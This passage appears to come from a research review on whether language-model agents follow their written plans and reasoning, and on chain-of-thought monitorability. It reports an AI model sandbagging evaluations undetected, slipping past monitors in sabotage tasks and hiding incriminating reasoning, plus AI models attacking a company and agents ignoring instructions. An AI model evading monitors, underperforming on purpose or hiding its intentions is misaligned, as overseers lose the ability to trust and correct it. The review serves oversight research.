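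Mouseli and Moayedi then made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and swapped the models' reasoning between the two histories. With the original reasoning, neither model moved the locked file. With the reasoning from the other history, Qwen3-8B moved it in 43 of 114 cases and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104. Swapping the history while keeping the reasoning changed the decision in at most two cases. The models therefore acted on the written reasoning even when the rest of the prompt contradicted it.

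Editing only the sentences about the lock changed just one decision, so the conclusion about what to do seems to matter more than the facts before it. When the file's lock had changed since the start, swapped reasoning still redirected Qwen3-8B but had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar experiment with 396 mismatched pairs of prompts and reasoning. The transplanted reasoning substantially influenced the next action, but less so when the model already strongly preferred a particular action.

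A plan that fully controls an agent also passes on its errors, so more influence isn't always better. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) describes an ALFWorld test in which researchers inserted a plausible but wrong reason for choosing the worse of two actions. The original model followed it 82 percent of the time, and a version trained with the paper's method followed it 28 percent. Deleting the reasoning lowered the trained model's accuracy only from 86.5 to 80.75 percent. When altering a plan has little effect, the agent may be ignoring its plans, or it may have recognized that the altered plan was wrong.

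Stored notes also go out of date. Mouseli and Moayedi looked at 75 cases in which a note correctly described a file as unlocked, but a later message meant that it had become locked. Without new reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 31 cases with its notes and 10 without them. With both the notes and new reasoning, it moved the file in 21. A to-do list could mislead an agent in the same way if the model doesn't reconsider it after each result.

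### Do agents carry out the plans they write?

A plan can influence an agent's next action without guiding the whole run. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three open models each write a plan and then work in an ordinary ReAct loop with the plan in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent carried out every checkable step in the planned order, with extra actions allowed in between.

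| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated home) | 27.4 | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Mind2Web (websites) | 44.6 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 25.4 | 23.5 | 12.1 |
| WebArena (websites) | 67.9 | 42.2 | 61.4 |

On ALFWorld, agents followed longer plans less often. They kept to 37 to 50 percent of plans with four or five steps, 5 to 21 percent of those with six or seven, and almost none of those with more than seven. Some decline is expected, because each extra step is another chance to depart from the plan.

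These figures probably make agents look less reliable than they are. An agent that finds the mug on the first desk should skip the step of checking the drawers, but the test would count that as a failure. The measurement is also imprecise. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the program's agreement with two people was 0.31 and 0.34, and the two people's agreement with each other was only 0.35.

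A scaffold can enforce a plan by having code choose the next step. On ALFWorld, this raised DeepSeek's success rate from 48 to 56 percent when the plan was fixed, and to 63 percent when the model could revise the remaining steps. Oota and colleagues emphasize a larger gain, to 92 percent, but that design made several complete attempts and picked the best. They also had a model grade the plans, and the grades had correlations of at most 0.18 with the agent's success, so a plan that reads well is weak evidence that the agent will succeed.

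Liu, Dehghan and colleagues measured how closely SWE-agent followed the plan that its developers wrote. Their score combines three numbers between 0 and 1:

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out, and order is the share that it began in the right sequence. Fidelity falls when the agent does things outside the plan. Suppose the plan is to find the code, reproduce the bug, fix it and check the fix, but the agent only finds the code and fixes the bug. Coverage and order are both 0.5 and fidelity is 1, so compliance is about 0.63.

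The models departed from the plan in different ways. Devstral-small followed the phases in order but added extra ones. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug, but followed the plan more closely on harder problems. DeepSeek-V3 added almost no phases but often skipped planned ones or changed their order.

High compliance doesn't prove that the plan caused the behavior, because Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini followed much of the same procedure without it. A better test is a plan that conflicts with what a model usually does. When the researchers changed the plan to put reproducing the bug after the fix, Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first. Its training seems to have influenced that choice more than the plan did.

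Standing instructions have a similar problem. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) examined 2,053 instructions that developers had written for coding agents. The agents followed 54.4 percent of the instructions in every relevant code change that the researchers checked, and 37.3 percent in none of those changes. A supervisor should therefore need only a few spot checks to find most of the instructions that an agent ignores.

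### Does the reasoning come before the choice?

Even if a model acts on its reasoning, the reasoning may justify a choice the network had already made. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Therefore I am. I Think* with two small reasoning models that had to decide whether to call a tool. A probe on the activations could predict the decision very well before the model had written any reasoning. The researchers then steered the activations toward or away from calling a tool. The strongest steering changed between 11 and 79 percent of decisions, depending on the model, benchmark and direction.

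With steering, the written reasoning often included a justification for the new choice. In one case, the user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool was for setting the volume. Without steering, the model's output was an explanation that it couldn't play music. With steering, its reasoning was that the user might want the song, so it should set the volume to 100.

This is good evidence that a chain of thought can be a rationalization, but weaker evidence that models usually decide before they reason. Esakkiraja and colleagues steered the activations before and throughout the reasoning, so the steering could have changed the decision at any point. The probe's early prediction also matched its prediction at the end of the reasoning only a little over 80 percent of the time, so some decisions probably changed along the way.

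The difference in tasks may explain much of the difference from Mouseli and Moayedi's results. A model can often tell at once that no tool fits a request. Working out whether a file is locked after several changes takes more steps, and writing them down helps. Reasoning text is therefore more likely to determine the model's action on problems that the network can't solve in one pass. Planning hours of work is probably such a problem, but neither study tested tasks nearly that long.

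### Can supervisors rely on readable plans?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini count readable plans as a major safety advantage. Ordinary training can teach a network the wrong goal, and its activations are hard to interpret. In a language agent, people can write the goal in plain language and read the agent's reasons. The paper starts from four probabilities by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which together give the chance that artificial general intelligence, once it exists, leads to catastrophe through loss of human control:

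0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.1

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents are a reason to lower this estimate about tenfold, to roughly 1 percent. That seems too optimistic, because their argument requires the text to control what the agent does, and the experiments suggest that it often does so only in part.

The philosopher Yum raises a different objection, that making AI systems do what their users want also helps users who want to cause harm. Kirk-Giannini shares some of this concern but replies that the original claim was only about humans losing control.

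Readable plans also lose value if planning moves into activations. Fortune (2025) reported a warning from 40 researchers that developers could lose the ability to follow models' reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past monitors during sabotage tasks.

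The design of OpenAI's Astra model added to the concern. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026) describes a "looped" network that passes activations through the same layers several times before writing anything. This saves computation, but nobody can read the intermediate steps. Several experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the method further. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible, and that monitoring could become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture.

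OpenAI's main reply is that the model still has to write out its reasoning on hard tasks. It found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra still seemed to struggle to conceal the reasoning that complex tasks need. If so, long plans should stay readable for longer than simple choices. OpenAI also found that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as the previous model in a simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks. But some of that drop could come from Astra being harder to monitor, if the system that raised the flags also reads chains of thought.

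A chain of thought can be useful to supervisors without being a complete account of a model's computation. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) therefore treats usefulness and completeness as separate questions. After several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators relied on the models' chains of thought to work out what had happened. OpenAI has said that its monitoring system would probably have caught the attack if it had been running.

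Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list five conditions for this kind of monitoring:

- The model needs written reasoning for complex tasks.
- People can read the reasoning.
- It reflects what the model actually computes.
- The monitor catches harmful behavior.
- Reading the reasoning catches more than watching actions alone.

They recommend that developers report a measure of each, and found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each reported only some of these measures. They also warn that penalizing a model for certain content in its reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions without changing its behavior.

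Supervisors who approve plans in advance face one more difficulty, because a good agent revises its plan. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) includes a "stability price", a penalty that rises the more the new plan differs from the one people approved. The size of the revision depends on how the steps depend on each other. If one of ten remaining steps becomes impossible and five others depend on it, the agent has to reconsider six steps. An ordinary to-do list doesn't record these dependencies, so neither the agent nor the supervisor can use it to work out how many steps a change affects. A scaffold could store the dependencies and request approval again when a change affects more than a set share of the plan.
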